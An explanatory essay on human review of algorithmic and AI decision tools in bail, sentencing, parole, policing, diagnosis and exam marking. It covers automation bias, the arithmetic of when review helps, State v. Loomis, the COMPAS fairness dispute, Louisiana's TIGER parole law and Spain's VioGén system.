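# Human oversight of AI in criminal justice, healthcare and education: what is required, why, and whether it works

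## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop?

Human oversight of AI means checking what an automated system produces and stepping in when the output is wrong or harmful. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) stress in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight has to be deliberate, with an organisation assigning it to particular people, training them, and judging their work by whether harm becomes rarer or milder. Courts, hospitals and exam boards mostly do this by keeping a *human in the loop*, meaning that a person must act on each output before it takes effect. That person, whether a judge, parole board member, clinician, teacher or official, is the reviewer. An override is a decision that departs from the system's recommendation.

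The phrase comes from control engineering. In a thermostat, a sensor reads the temperature, a switch acts on the reading, and the sensor picks up the result, forming a loop. *Humanwashing* (2026) traces the human version to an engineering diagram by Sheridan and colleagues, in which a machine's circuit of sensors and motors is extended to include an operator, but objects that decision systems contain no such circuit. Other fields have since adapted the term. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the human in the loop prevents accidents in aviation, authorises the strike in autonomous weapons, and in machine learning supplies corrections that train the model. The term's use in courtrooms and hospitals is closest to its use in weapons, because a person has to approve the decision.

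### Three decisions, from input to outcome

Police arrest a man for burglary, and a judge must decide whether he waits for his trial at home and on what conditions. Many American courts give the judge a risk assessment tool, a formula or model that turns facts about a person into a score for the risk of some future event. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures built one such tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), from about 750,000 past cases. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted it statewide, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment*, a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which helps courts use the tool. The PSA is a published points table that doesn't learn or adapt, and anyone with the man's record could calculate his score by hand.

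Staff enter nine factors, including the defendant's age at arrest, whether the current charge is violent, earlier convictions and missed court dates. According to the organisation's table of *PSA Factors and Pretrial Outcomes*, a pending charge counts towards all three of the tool's forecasts, while a court date missed more than two years ago counts towards only one. The *PSA Scoring App* calculates two scores from 1 to 6, one for the likelihood of failing to appear in court and one for the likelihood of a new arrest. It sometimes also returns a flag for a raised likelihood of a new arrest for a violent offence.

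To turn the scores into a recommendation, each jurisdiction writes its own Release Conditions Matrix, a grid that matches scores to suggested conditions of release. The organisation's *PSA Requirements* (2022) advise courts to keep detention and money bail out of the grid, and to describe the scores as a likelihood of success. So the judge might read that people with a record like the man's usually come back to court, and that the grid suggests a regular check-in. She typically also has details of the evidence and of his job, housing and family, and she may hear from prosecution, defence and victims. She decides the order, and can override the grid by setting tighter or looser conditions, or by detaining him on grounds set by state law rather than the grid. She cannot observe the behaviour the score predicts, because it has not happened yet.

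A radiologist is better placed to check an AI tool's output, because she can examine the scan herself. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a tool analyses a CT scan of a patient's head for bleeding in the brain, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. Such tools generally learn from past scans, and no one can read their rules off a page as a defence lawyer can read the PSA's. The radiologist looks at the highlighted regions, and ideally at the rest of the scan, and writes the diagnosis. If she thinks the tool has marked a harmless shadow, she overrides it and leaves the bleed out of her report. A senior radiologist may later audit finished reports, and a safety officer may watch for drift, the change in a model's accuracy over time.

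The reviewer of an exam script can again see everything, though the right answer is partly a matter of judgment. The case is hypothetical in England for now, at least with AI as the only marker, because the exams regulator, Ofqual, defines an assessor as a person. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* explains this to schools and colleges. If an exam board used AI to propose marks, software would first have to turn most scripts into text, because they are handwritten. Williamson's *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, warns that recognition software built on language models can replace an unusual word with a common one, or quietly correct a pupil's mistake, which may be what the exam is testing. A language model would then receive the text and the mark scheme and return a mark, say 14 out of 20. It might return a different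 mark for the same script on a second run. The examiner would see the script, the scheme and the proposed mark, and confirm or change the mark.

Williamson lists two problems among the drawbacks of having an examiner review every AI mark. If the examiner reads each script as carefully as before, the board saves no work. If she glances at the AI's mark and looks for reasons to agree, she is anchored to it and her review becomes a formality. Alternatively, the examiner and the AI can mark separately, and the script goes for review if their marks differ widely.

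### In the loop, on the loop, and neither

A human *on* the loop monitors a system that acts by itself, and can step in. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a causal test for telling this apart from a human *in* the loop. The test is whether a decision would still be made without the person. A judge is in the loop because there is no bail order without her. If an exam board releases AI marks automatically while examiners check a sample and can stop or change them, the examiners are on the loop, because the marks would go out without them. The same radiologist can be in both positions. She is in the loop for a report she must sign, and on the loop for the queue if the tool moves suspicious scans to the front and she can reorder them. A system is fully automated when its output takes effect and no one is watching with the power to stop it.

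People use the term in different ways. *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces definitions that an EU expert group issued in 2019. The group defined a human in the loop as someone who can intervene in every decision cycle, but conceded that this is often neither possible nor desirable. It defined a human on the loop as someone who intervenes during design and monitors the system in operation.

On the causal test, a person whose sign-off is compulsory is in the loop, however routine the signing has become. Calling her "in the loop" therefore describes her place in the process without showing whether she thinks about what she signs. *Humanwashing* argues that placing people in, on or beside the loop "does little to communicate what is actually happening". *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, says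 that a reviewer who accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it has in effect made the process automated.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) summarises a further distinction from Baum and Laux that matters as much in practice. The person and the system may reach their judgments independently, or the system's output may already form part of the person's judgment. An examiner who marks without seeing the system's mark judges independently. The system's output is already part of the judgment when an examiner starts from its mark of 14, or when a radiologist looks first at the region it has highlighted.

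### Names for the mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output more than its reliability warrants. It produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, the reviewer acts on a wrong recommendation, as when a radiologist reports a nonexistent bleed because the tool highlighted one. In an omission error, the reviewer misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist passes a scan as clear because the tool left a real bleed unmarked. Experienced clinicians are also susceptible, as later sections on measured error-catching show.

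A false positive is a case wrongly flagged, and a false negative is a case wrongly left unflagged, regardless of who or what caused the error. The radiologist's commission error above leads to a false positive and her omission error to a false negative, but she could produce either result without AI.

In bail cases, a risk score describes a group, so it cannot be right or wrong about one person. If 30 in every 100 people with a certain score miss a court date, the score is not wrong about the 70 who turn up. A yes/no decision based on the score, such as treating everyone who has it as likely to abscond, can be right or wrong about an individual. But if a judge detains someone, no one learns whether that person would have come back.

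### The arithmetic of review

Whether review makes yes/no decisions more accurate depends on three numbers. Let the AI be wrong in a share *e* of cases. Let the reviewer catch a share *d* of its errors and put them right, and let her wrongly overturn a share *f* of its correct outputs. The AI alone has an accuracy of 1 − e. Review adds the errors she corrects and subtracts the good outputs she spoils:

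accuracy with review = (1 − e) + e × d − (1 − e) × f

So review raises accuracy only if **e × d > (1 − e) × f**. Here are three cases, each with 100 decisions.

| AI wrong (e) | Errors caught (d) | Correct outputs overturned (f) | Corrected | Spoiled | Right before review | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 6 | 4.5 | 90 | 91.5 |
| 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 4 | 4.5 | 90 | 89.5 |
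| 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 98 | 94.3 |

The top and bottom rows describe the same reviewer with the same habits. She improves a system that errs ten times in a hundred but worsens one that errs twice, because the better system gives her only two errors to catch and 98 correct outputs she might wrongly overturn. Rearranging the condition as d/f > (1 − e)/e shows how steeply the required ratio rises as the error rate e falls. She must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one when e is 0.10, and more than 49 times as likely when e is 0.02.

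The condition assumes that overturning a wrong answer gives the right one, which is always true when there are only two possible answers. But a reviewer can replace a wrong mark out of 20 with another wrong mark, so in that case *d* should count only the changes that give the right mark.

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an essay by psychologists and other researchers, describes a hypothetical hospital where an AI called DocBot diagnoses correctly in 90% of cases and the doctors overseeing it in 80%. It asks how often the doctors will be able to tell DocBot's right answers from its wrong ones. If each diagnosis is a yes/no question and the doctor overrides DocBot whenever she disagrees, every final answer is her own and accuracy drops to 80%. If her mistakes are unrelated to DocBot's, she disagrees in 26 of 100 cases, and DocBot is right in 18 of those. Disagreement alone is therefore poor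 grounds for an override, and she needs to reserve overrides for cases where she has seen something decisive.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick signals out of noise, describes this choosiness precisely. It distinguishes a person's sensitivity, which is how well she can tell signal from noise, from her threshold, which is how much evidence she wants before she acts. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to reviewers, with the AI's inaccurate or unfair outputs as the signal. If a reviewer changes her threshold but not her sensitivity, *d* and *f* rise or fall together.

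The theory usually assumes that the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width. On that assumption, we can calculate the best threshold for the reviewer in the top row while holding her sensitivity fixed. If the AI errs in 10% of cases, she would catch about 42% of the errors and overturn fewer than 2% of the correct outputs, for a gain of 2.6 cases per hundred instead of 1.5. If the AI errs in 2% of cases, she would catch only about 14% of the errors and overturn roughly one correct output in 740. Over 10,000 cases, she would correct 27 errors and spoil 13 correct outputs. Being more selective would keep her from doing net harm in this second case, but at her level of skill she would add almost no benefit.

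In practice, *d* may not stay constant either. The EDPS notes that people watching a system grow less vigilant when it seldom fails visibly. A better AI can therefore raise the standard a reviewer has to meet while making her less able to meet it.

These figures count every mistake as equally bad, which is plainly false in a hospital. In the bottom row, review corrects 1.2 cases and spoils 4.9, so accuracy falls by 3.7 points. Suppose the 1.2 are bleeds that the tool missed and the radiologist caught, and the 4.9 are false alarms that she raised on healthy patients. Review still leaves the patients better off as a group if a missed bleed is more than about four times as harmful as a false alarm (4.9 divided by 1.2). If the 1.2 are instead false alarms that she removed and the 4.9 are real bleeds that she dismissed, review is much worse than the accuracy figure suggests.

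When one kind of error is worse than the other, a human reviewer should also override the AI more readily in one direction. If a missed bleed is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, a radiologist should report a possible bleed on an unflagged scan once she puts the chance above one in 21, and should clear a flagged scan only when she puts the chance below that. For bail, how to weigh the errors is a matter of law and politics. The US Supreme Court has called liberty the norm and detention before trial the "carefully limited exception", which gives heavy weight to the harm of wrongly holding someone, while a court that fears another violent offence will weigh the errors differently. An exam board has to decide how bad it is to wrongly fail a candidate compared with wrongly passing one.

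A reviewer's own threshold, meaning how much evidence she needs before saying yes, can also shift without her noticing and without affecting the accuracy figures. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, some saw a yes/no recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some got help exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that the theme was there, especially when the recommendation came with an explanation, so more of their mistakes were false positives. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept much the same threshold as people with no AI, but took 48.5 seconds a puzzle, against 28.9 for those given a recommendation without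 an explanation. Knowing more about the task made people better at telling true themes from false ones but did not steady their threshold. The participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so the size of the effect may differ for a radiologist or a judge. Still, an evaluation that reports only accuracy would miss this kind of shift in settings where a false positive can mean prison or surgery.

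## Why are bail, parole, diagnosis and grading singled out for human review?

Legislators and court officials ask for human review mostly where a mistake can take away someone's liberty or harm their health or prospects. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and concluded that they rest on the assumption that people are able to oversee the algorithms, which few policymakers had examined. How much this matters depends on the reason for involving a person.

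Supporters of review give at least five reasons. Mistakes do grave harm that is hard to undo, and the reviewer may know facts that the model lacks. Institutions owe each person judgment as an individual. The person must be able to contest the decision, and somebody must answer for it. The first two reasons concern accuracy, so they fail if the reviewer makes decisions worse. The other three can hold even if the reviewer is no more accurate than the machine, though she must then meet other requirements. Most of the evidence below concerns simple statistical risk scores in American courts, where the debate is most developed.

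### Grave harm and missing facts

A man who spends a month in jail before trial cannot get the month back. A wrong exam mark is easier to correct because the board can mark the script again, but by then a university may have given the candidate's place to someone else. High stakes explain why people worry about these decisions, but they don't show that a human should check them. They are a reason to want the more accurate decision-maker, and a reviewer who introduces more errors than she corrects does more harm as the stakes rise. If a decision can't be reversed, that is a reason to delay it before it takes effect, and requiring a signature is one way to do so.

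The argument that tools lack relevant facts is more promising. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) represents a tool's prediction as f(X), where X is the recorded information, such as age and earlier convictions, and a judge's prediction as g(X, U, ε). U stands for relevant facts that the tool never receives, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε is noise, such as the judge's tiredness or the defendant's manner in court. The judge receives U and ε together, so the extra information helps her predict only if she can distinguish them. When a defendant cries, for example, she may have learned something about his future conduct, or only that he cries easily.

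Sometimes a missing fact changes what should be done about a prediction without changing the prediction itself. *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) describes a hypothetical student who keeps doing badly in exams. A teacher talks to the student, learns of caring duties at home, and offers later deadlines or tutoring. The low marks may have been accurate, but the teacher still had to work out how the school should respond to them, and more accurate software would not have settled that.

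### *State v. Loomis* and the right to individual judgment

In 2013 Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five counts over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool that uses an interview and a criminal file to rate people from one to ten. Its maker, Northpointe, keeps the weights secret, though attempts to reconstruct them suggest the formula is close to a simple linear one. Loomis scored high on all three risk scales. The judge cited the scores, along with the crime and his record, in ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

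Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not check a secret formula, that the score took account of his sex, and that it described a group when he had a right to an individual sentence. In *State v. Loomis*, Justice Bradley (2016), writing for the Wisconsin Supreme Court, conceded much of the last point. A defence expert had compared COMPAS to car insurance, which sorts drivers into risk groups, and the state's corrections department acknowledged that a person with no violent offence could score high for violence. But the department also expected its staff to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases, and the court expected judges to use the same discretion. It upheld the sentence because judges can weigh the score against everything else they know about the defendant and reject it, which made the tool's lawfulness depend on human review.

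The court let judges use a score to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to assess whether community supervision would be safe, and to set its terms. It barred them from using a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor on community supervision, and it required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. The permitted and barred uses are hard to separate, because if a judge concludes, partly from a score, that supervision would be unsafe, prison is usually the only option left. Chief Justice Roggensack added that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. The trial judge had said that the sentence would have been the same without the score, and it is hard to see how an appeal court could test that claim.

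Sentencing reports that contain COMPAS scores also had to carry five warnings:

- Northpointe has used its trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have questioned whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it on a Wisconsin population. Such tools also need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
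- Northpointe developed it for corrections officials deciding on treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

A comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, also titled *State v. Loomis* (2017), called the warnings ineffective. A judge who reads them learns to be sceptical but not how strong the criticisms are, so she can't know how far to discount a score. She can't work it out herself, because the method is secret and most judges lack the training. Justice Abrahamson admitted in her concurrence that the Wisconsin Supreme Court itself had not understood COMPAS, and the court had refused Northpointe's offer of a brief explaining it. The comment's last objection was that professional bodies urge judges to use these tools, and that judges tend to anchor on a score once they have seen it.

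A later experiment supported the critics, at least for lay people. *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested the court's warnings. According to Max Planck Law's summary, 878 Americans with jury experience judged fifty past cases with known outcomes. The warnings changed their estimates of the risk and their confidence, but not whether they granted bail. Plainer wording made no real difference. Strong graphical warnings, combined with feedback and payment for correct answers, made people follow the advice less, but they departed from it more when it was closer to the truth. Judges might react differently, but the result gives no reason to expect warnings to help them.

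Judges also rely on generalisations when they assess an individual. A judge who thinks that young men with long records tend to reoffend is reasoning from a group, though a smaller one that she remembers imperfectly. The stronger reason in *Loomis* for requiring individual judgment is that a sentence has purposes besides preventing crime. It should also reflect what the offender deserves, which no forecast of his behaviour can measure. Daly, in *Artificial Administration in Action*, reads the ruling in this way, as an attempt to keep sentencing primarily a moral judgment, supported by statistics, and doubts that the compromise will last. Lu (2025) describes precedent on such tools as still limited and *Loomis* as the foundational framework, though only a state-level one.

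The argument carries less weight for bail, diagnosis and grading. Bail judges have a narrower task, which is largely prediction. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) describes it as releasing most defendants while minimising missed court dates and new crimes. Patients want the right diagnosis more than a personal one, although their wishes matter a great deal when choosing treatment. Examiners should mark a script without regard to who wrote it.

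### Contesting a decision, and answering for it

Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers listed with his scores, including an entry for twelve earlier arrests, but he couldn't check how COMPAS turned them into a rating. Citron, in *(Un)Fairness of Risk Scores in Criminal Sentencing*, described his complaint as the unfairness of relying on a score that nobody can interrogate. Having a judge review the score doesn't solve this, because the judge couldn't see the weights either. A published points table like the PSA gives a defendant more grounds for a challenge, whether or not anyone reviews its output. To contest a decision, a person needs a stated reason and someone with the power to change the result. That reviewer doesn't have to be more accurate than the tool on average, and only has to look at the cases people bring to her.

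Accountability can justify human review even when the human is less accurate than the AI. Corrêa and colleagues point out that a doctor who confirms an AI's diagnosis can compensate a victim and fear the consequences of a mistake, while software can do neither. But it would be unjust to blame the doctor for an error she had no time or information to catch, so accountability requires real control over the outcome. Green argues that oversight policies often blame front-line staff without giving them that control, which lets vendors and agencies shift responsibility onto them. A hospital or a manufacturer can also pay compensation, which weakens the case for requiring a doctor to approve every scan.

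Of the reasons for human review, dignity and legitimacy depend least on accuracy. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary published by In Principle, traces the EU's oversight rules to respect for human autonomy, a principle meant to hold even where AI exceeds human ability. Anyone who thinks it degrading for a machine to send a person to prison will still think so if the machine is right more often. Legitimacy is partly an empirical matter because it depends on what people will accept. In experiments on policing, school admissions and refugee placement, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found that people rated fully machine-based decisions the least fair. Beliefs about accuracy explained part of the difference, so public acceptance might shift as people come to trust the machines.

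### The COMPAS dispute, and a choice no reviewer can make

Seven weeks before the *Loomis* ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis that made COMPAS the standard example of a biased algorithm. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who reoffended, it had rated 48% of white defendants as low risk, compared with 28% of black defendants.

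Northpointe replied that a high rating was about equally reliable for both groups. ProPublica's own figures support this, since predictions of reoffending came true for 63% of black and 59% of white defendants. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a date-handling mistake that had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, but correcting it barely changed the false positive and false negative rates. Both sides' calculations were broadly right, but they disagreed about which number measures fairness.

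If two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool can be equally sensitive and equally reliable in both and still wrongly flag people in one group more often. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, of whom 500 in the first and 200 in the second will reoffend. In both groups, the tool flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. In the first group, it correctly flags 300 people and wrongly flags 200, which is 40% of the 500 who would not reoffend. In the second, it correctly flags 120 and wrongly flags 80, which is 10% of the 800 who would not reoffend. A person who would not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

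Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relation. Let p be the base rate (the share of the group that reoffends), v the share of flags that are right, and c the share of reoffenders caught. Then:

share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

Suppose 60% of the people a risk tool flags go on to reoffend, and the tool flags 60% of all those who reoffend. In a group where half the people reoffend, it wrongly flags 40% of those who don't. In a group where 20% reoffend, it wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. If an imperfect tool matches on the first two measures across groups that reoffend at different rates, the shares it wrongly flags have to differ. In the Broward County data used in "Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact", 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

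A designer can equalise the wrongly flagged shares, but something else then gives way. Each cell shows the first group and then the second.

| What the designer makes equal | Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | Reoffenders caught | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate and reliability of flags | 40% / 10% | 60% / 60% | 60% / 60% |
| Catch rate and wrongful flags | 40% / 40% | 60% / 60% | 60% / 27% |
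| Reliability of flags and wrongful flags | 10% / 10% | 15% / 60% | 60% / 60% |

The middle row means flagging another 240 harmless people in the second group, which helps nobody. The bottom row means ignoring three-quarters of the flags in the first group, so the tool misses 425 of that group's 500 reoffenders. A better tool would narrow the gaps, but according to *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017), only equal base rates or perfect prediction would remove the conflict. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a similar conflict for scores before they are converted into yes/no flags.

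Researchers disagree about which kind of equality matters most. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as the measure of fairness, and notes that base rates differ far more between men and women than between racial groups. For example, 61.2% of the men COMPAS rated high risk reoffended, compared with 47.5% of the women. But Chouldechova shows that if a high rating brings a harsher penalty, unequal false positive rates mean that people who would not reoffend are treated more harshly, on average, in one group than in the other. The base rates are also open to question, because ProPublica mostly counted a new arrest as reoffending, and arrests depend on where the police look.

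A judge who sees one defendant and one score can't see a tool's false positive rate, which is measured across thousands of cases. To even out the rates herself, she would have to require a higher score before detaining members of one group, which amounts to setting a race-based policy on her own, without authority. Whoever builds the tool and sets its cut-offs has already made that choice. Chouldechova cites estimates that a missed reoffender is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as harmful as a wrongful flag. A county that accepts the low figure should set a very different cut-off from one that accepts the high figure, and a judge can't tell which figure is right by reviewing individual cases.

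### The alternative is also flawed

Defenders of algorithms reply that humans are no better. Solove and Matsumi (2024) call this the "Awful Human Argument" in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* and think it is far too optimistic about machines, but the evidence about humans is hard to dismiss. Horan's *Why different judges give dramatically different punishments* describes a 1974 study in which 50 judges set sentences for identical hypothetical cases. Their sentences ranged from one to ten years for the same heroin dealer and from five to eighteen years for the same bank robber.

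The Cambridge Institute of Criminology describes a study by a doctoral student, Uhl, that used Poland's judicial exam, in which candidates spend about six hours on one detailed criminal file. Some candidates gave the defendant a small fine and others a long prison term. Their careers depend on the result, so the study largely avoids the objection that nothing is at stake in hypothetical cases. Sentences also vary widely in real courts. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* compares judges only with colleagues in the same US federal courthouse, so that they draw on similar cases. In 88 of 159 courthouses, the median sentences of the harshest and the most lenient judge differed by more than a year.

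At the bail stage, Law360's *Study Shows NYC Judges Who Are More Likely To Incarcerate* reports on an analysis of more than 48,000 New York City cases. After adjusting for 16 factors, the researchers found a substantially greater risk of detention before 14 judges. A judge's previous career also seems to matter. Inquest's *When the Judge Used to Wear Blue* reports that judges with a law enforcement background detain more people and set higher bail. It also notes that a hearing can be over in minutes, which leaves little time to discover the facts that a tool lacks.

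Inconsistent bail decisions do not affect everyone equally. Arnold and colleagues found that white defendants in New York City were 6.8 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to be released before trial. To find out how much of that gap reflected differences in risk, they used the near-random assignment of cases to judges. When a judge releases almost everyone, researchers can observe how nearly the whole pool of defendants behaves, so they used the most lenient judges to estimate the average risk in each group. They then compared release rates for Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Discrimination accounted for 4.2 of the 6.8 points, and 87% of the judges discriminated against Black defendants. Doctors' decisions also vary, and in parallel work cited by Arnold and colleagues, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu modelled differences in physicians' skill and preferences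 when diagnosing pneumonia.

Giving such judges a tool to review doesn't make them neutral. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City’s Pretrial Release Assessment* covers violent felony cases from 2021 to 2023 in which the city's tool recommended release without conditions. Judges granted that release to 43% of white people, 32% of Hispanic people and 26% of Black people. This disparity arose during human review, which is supposed to protect people from the algorithm. The cases may have differed in ways the tool did not record, so the gap alone doesn't prove bias.

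It doesn't follow that the tool should decide alone. Algorithms outperform judges in some simulations, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find the evidence mixed, and a tool built on arrest records can inherit police bias. A biased tool also repeats its error in every courtroom that uses it, whereas a biased judge affects only the people who come before her, and a higher court may reverse her. But the tool's bias is much easier to expose. ProPublica did it with a public records request and some arithmetic, while measuring the judges' bias took a natural experiment.

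## Which failures led to the demand for human oversight?

The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis was free to reject his COMPAS score, and the Wisconsin court upheld the sentence largely for that reason. Other institutions have given people less freedom to reject a tool's output, or have given it only formally. A 1995 European directive already restricted fully automated decisions, so the demand for human oversight did not begin with any one scandal. But five failures, in a parole system, a police service, an insurer, a hospital and an exam system, raise the question of whether a human reviewer would have helped. Four of the tools are fairly simple statistical formulas, and the workings of the fifth, the insurer's, are not public.

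### Louisiana's parole law

About a decade ago, Louisiana's corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University developed a risk assessment tool called TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry) to help prison staff decide who needed which classes or counselling. When ProPublica investigated the tool with the newsroom Verite News, Keith Nordyke, one of the tool's creators, said prisons were supposed to give the people most likely to reoffend extensive therapy, addiction counselling and job training. From 2018, the scores were also one of many factors in the parole process.

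In March 2024 Governor Jeff Landry signed a law that lets people already in prison seek parole only if TIGER rates them low risk. The legislature also abolished parole for nearly everyone who commits a crime after 1 August 2024. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, have moderate or high risk ratings, although some would be ineligible anyway. Seven criminal justice experts told the reporters that no other state uses risk scores to exclude large parts of its prison population automatically.

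Calvin Alexander was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and had served more than half of a 20-year sentence for drug offences. In prison he had trained in a trade, taken anger management classes and joined a drug treatment programme. Two months before his parole hearing, set for September, he learned of the rule in a letter from officials, which said his moderate TIGER score made him ineligible. Nothing he did in prison could lower that score, because TIGER relies mostly on facts such as work history, age at first arrest and earlier parole violations.

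Three years earlier, Alonzo Allen had gone before the board with the same score and a similar record. A board member asked him whether the instrument might be wrong, the prison warden praised his work on his addiction, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later, he was driving a truck and had kept to the terms of his parole. Reporters chose this example, so it can't establish that the board generally judged better than the score, but it shows the kind of evidence that the law now keeps the board from hearing.

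The number of parole hearings fell from 1,785 in the two years before Landry took office to 714 in his first two years, according to a later ProPublica analysis. TIGER explains only part of the fall. The same law requires three years of clean conduct in prison instead of one, and Ray Soileau, whom the board refused, must now wait five years to reapply instead of two. The board's executive director also points to a 2017 reform that made more nonviolent offenders eligible, causing a temporary surge in hearings that faded as those prisoners went home. Between August and mid-December 2024, the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of risk scores, not counting prisoners who were never given a hearing date. Landry's first two years also include about seven months before the rule took effect.

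The board itself has become stricter. It freed 48% of the people it heard in the earlier period (858 people) and 26% in the later one (185 people). At the old rate, the later period's 714 hearings would have freed about 340 people. Release now requires a unanimous vote, and Landry has appointed five of the seven members. Restoring Alexander's hearing would therefore have given him a chance of release, though a smaller one than Allen had.

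In Louisiana, the failure was a law that removed human review, rather than a mistake by a reviewer. The parole board can no longer hear cases with a moderate or high risk score. It still hears cases with low scores and can refuse them, so human judgment can now only make the outcome harsher than the score suggests. Better software would not fix this. Even if a well-calibrated tool predicted that 40 of every 100 people with a disqualifying score would reoffend, the law would still deny a hearing to the other 60. The bill's author, Senator Patrick McMath, argued that hopeless petitions were crowding out deserving ones, but the board's caseload had already dropped by 40% between 2016 and 2023. If efficiency was the aim, the state could have used the score to decide whose case the board heard first.

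### VioGén and the Spanish police

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer fills in 35 items about the attack, the man and her circumstances. VioGén, a system the Interior Ministry introduced in 2007, adds up the weighted answers and assigns a risk level, which police can override. The level determines how much protection she gets, from follow-up calls at the lowest level to a 24-hour guard at the highest. Judges also see it when she asks for a restraining order.

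According to a New York Times investigation carried by The Star, officials said that police accept the score about 95% of the time. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), a critical study by Eticas, a group that audits algorithms, traces this figure to work published in 2014, before the ministry revised the questionnaire in 2019. The study also reports that officers could raise the level but never lower it, so 95% acceptance means that they raised about one score in twenty.

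That rate does not prove negligence. Ministry figures show that about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated low reported being harmed again, so an officer with perfect foresight would have left roughly nine in ten of those scores alone. No one outside the ministry can say whether officers raised the right scores. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that researchers don't have good answers about how officers use the tool (*Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*).

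The Times examined judicial reports on 98 women who were killed after an assessment, and found that VioGén had rated 55 of them (56%) at negligible or low risk. By Eticas' figures, these two levels made up 94% of active cases in 2015 and 87% in 2021. If the ratings carried no information, the share among the women killed would have been higher, so the tool does identify some of the danger, although it rated more than half of these victims at the levels where the police do least.

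The ministry replies that the risk scores of women who were later killed are a poor test of VioGén. Some were killed more than a year after their first assessment, and others were killed by a different partner. Homicide is also extremely rare. Of 814,000 women who had reported violence since 2007, 247 had been killed after an assessment, or about one in 3,300, and no officer could reliably identify those women by reading a form. The ministry credits VioGén with helping to cut repeat attacks from 40% of cases to about 15%. If the tool caused that drop, it would matter far more than the homicide figures, but Spain also changed its laws and policing over those years, and there is no comparison group.

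One case suggests where a reviewer might have made a difference. Lobna Hemid went to the police near Madrid in January 2022 after her husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. She was tired and wanted to get home. VioGén rated her at low risk, and the police accepted the rating. Her neighbours had heard her screams, but they told the Times that officers never interviewed them. Her husband left custody the next day, ignored a restraining order, and killed her seven weeks after the attack. An officer who only looked at the score more sceptically might have found nothing wrong with it, because changing it would have required facts that nobody had collected.

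Stefany González Escarraman's husband had punched and choked her, but VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The next day a judge refused her a restraining order, citing the score and the husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later, in 2016, and in 2020 her family won a verdict against the state for failing to assess the risk and protect her adequately. She nominally had two human checks, the officer and the judge, but both drew on the same questionnaire. Judges do not have to follow the score. María del Carmen Gutiérrez, who sits in Málaga's gender violence court, told the BBC that she sometimes grants orders to women with low scores and sometimes sees no danger where the score is high.

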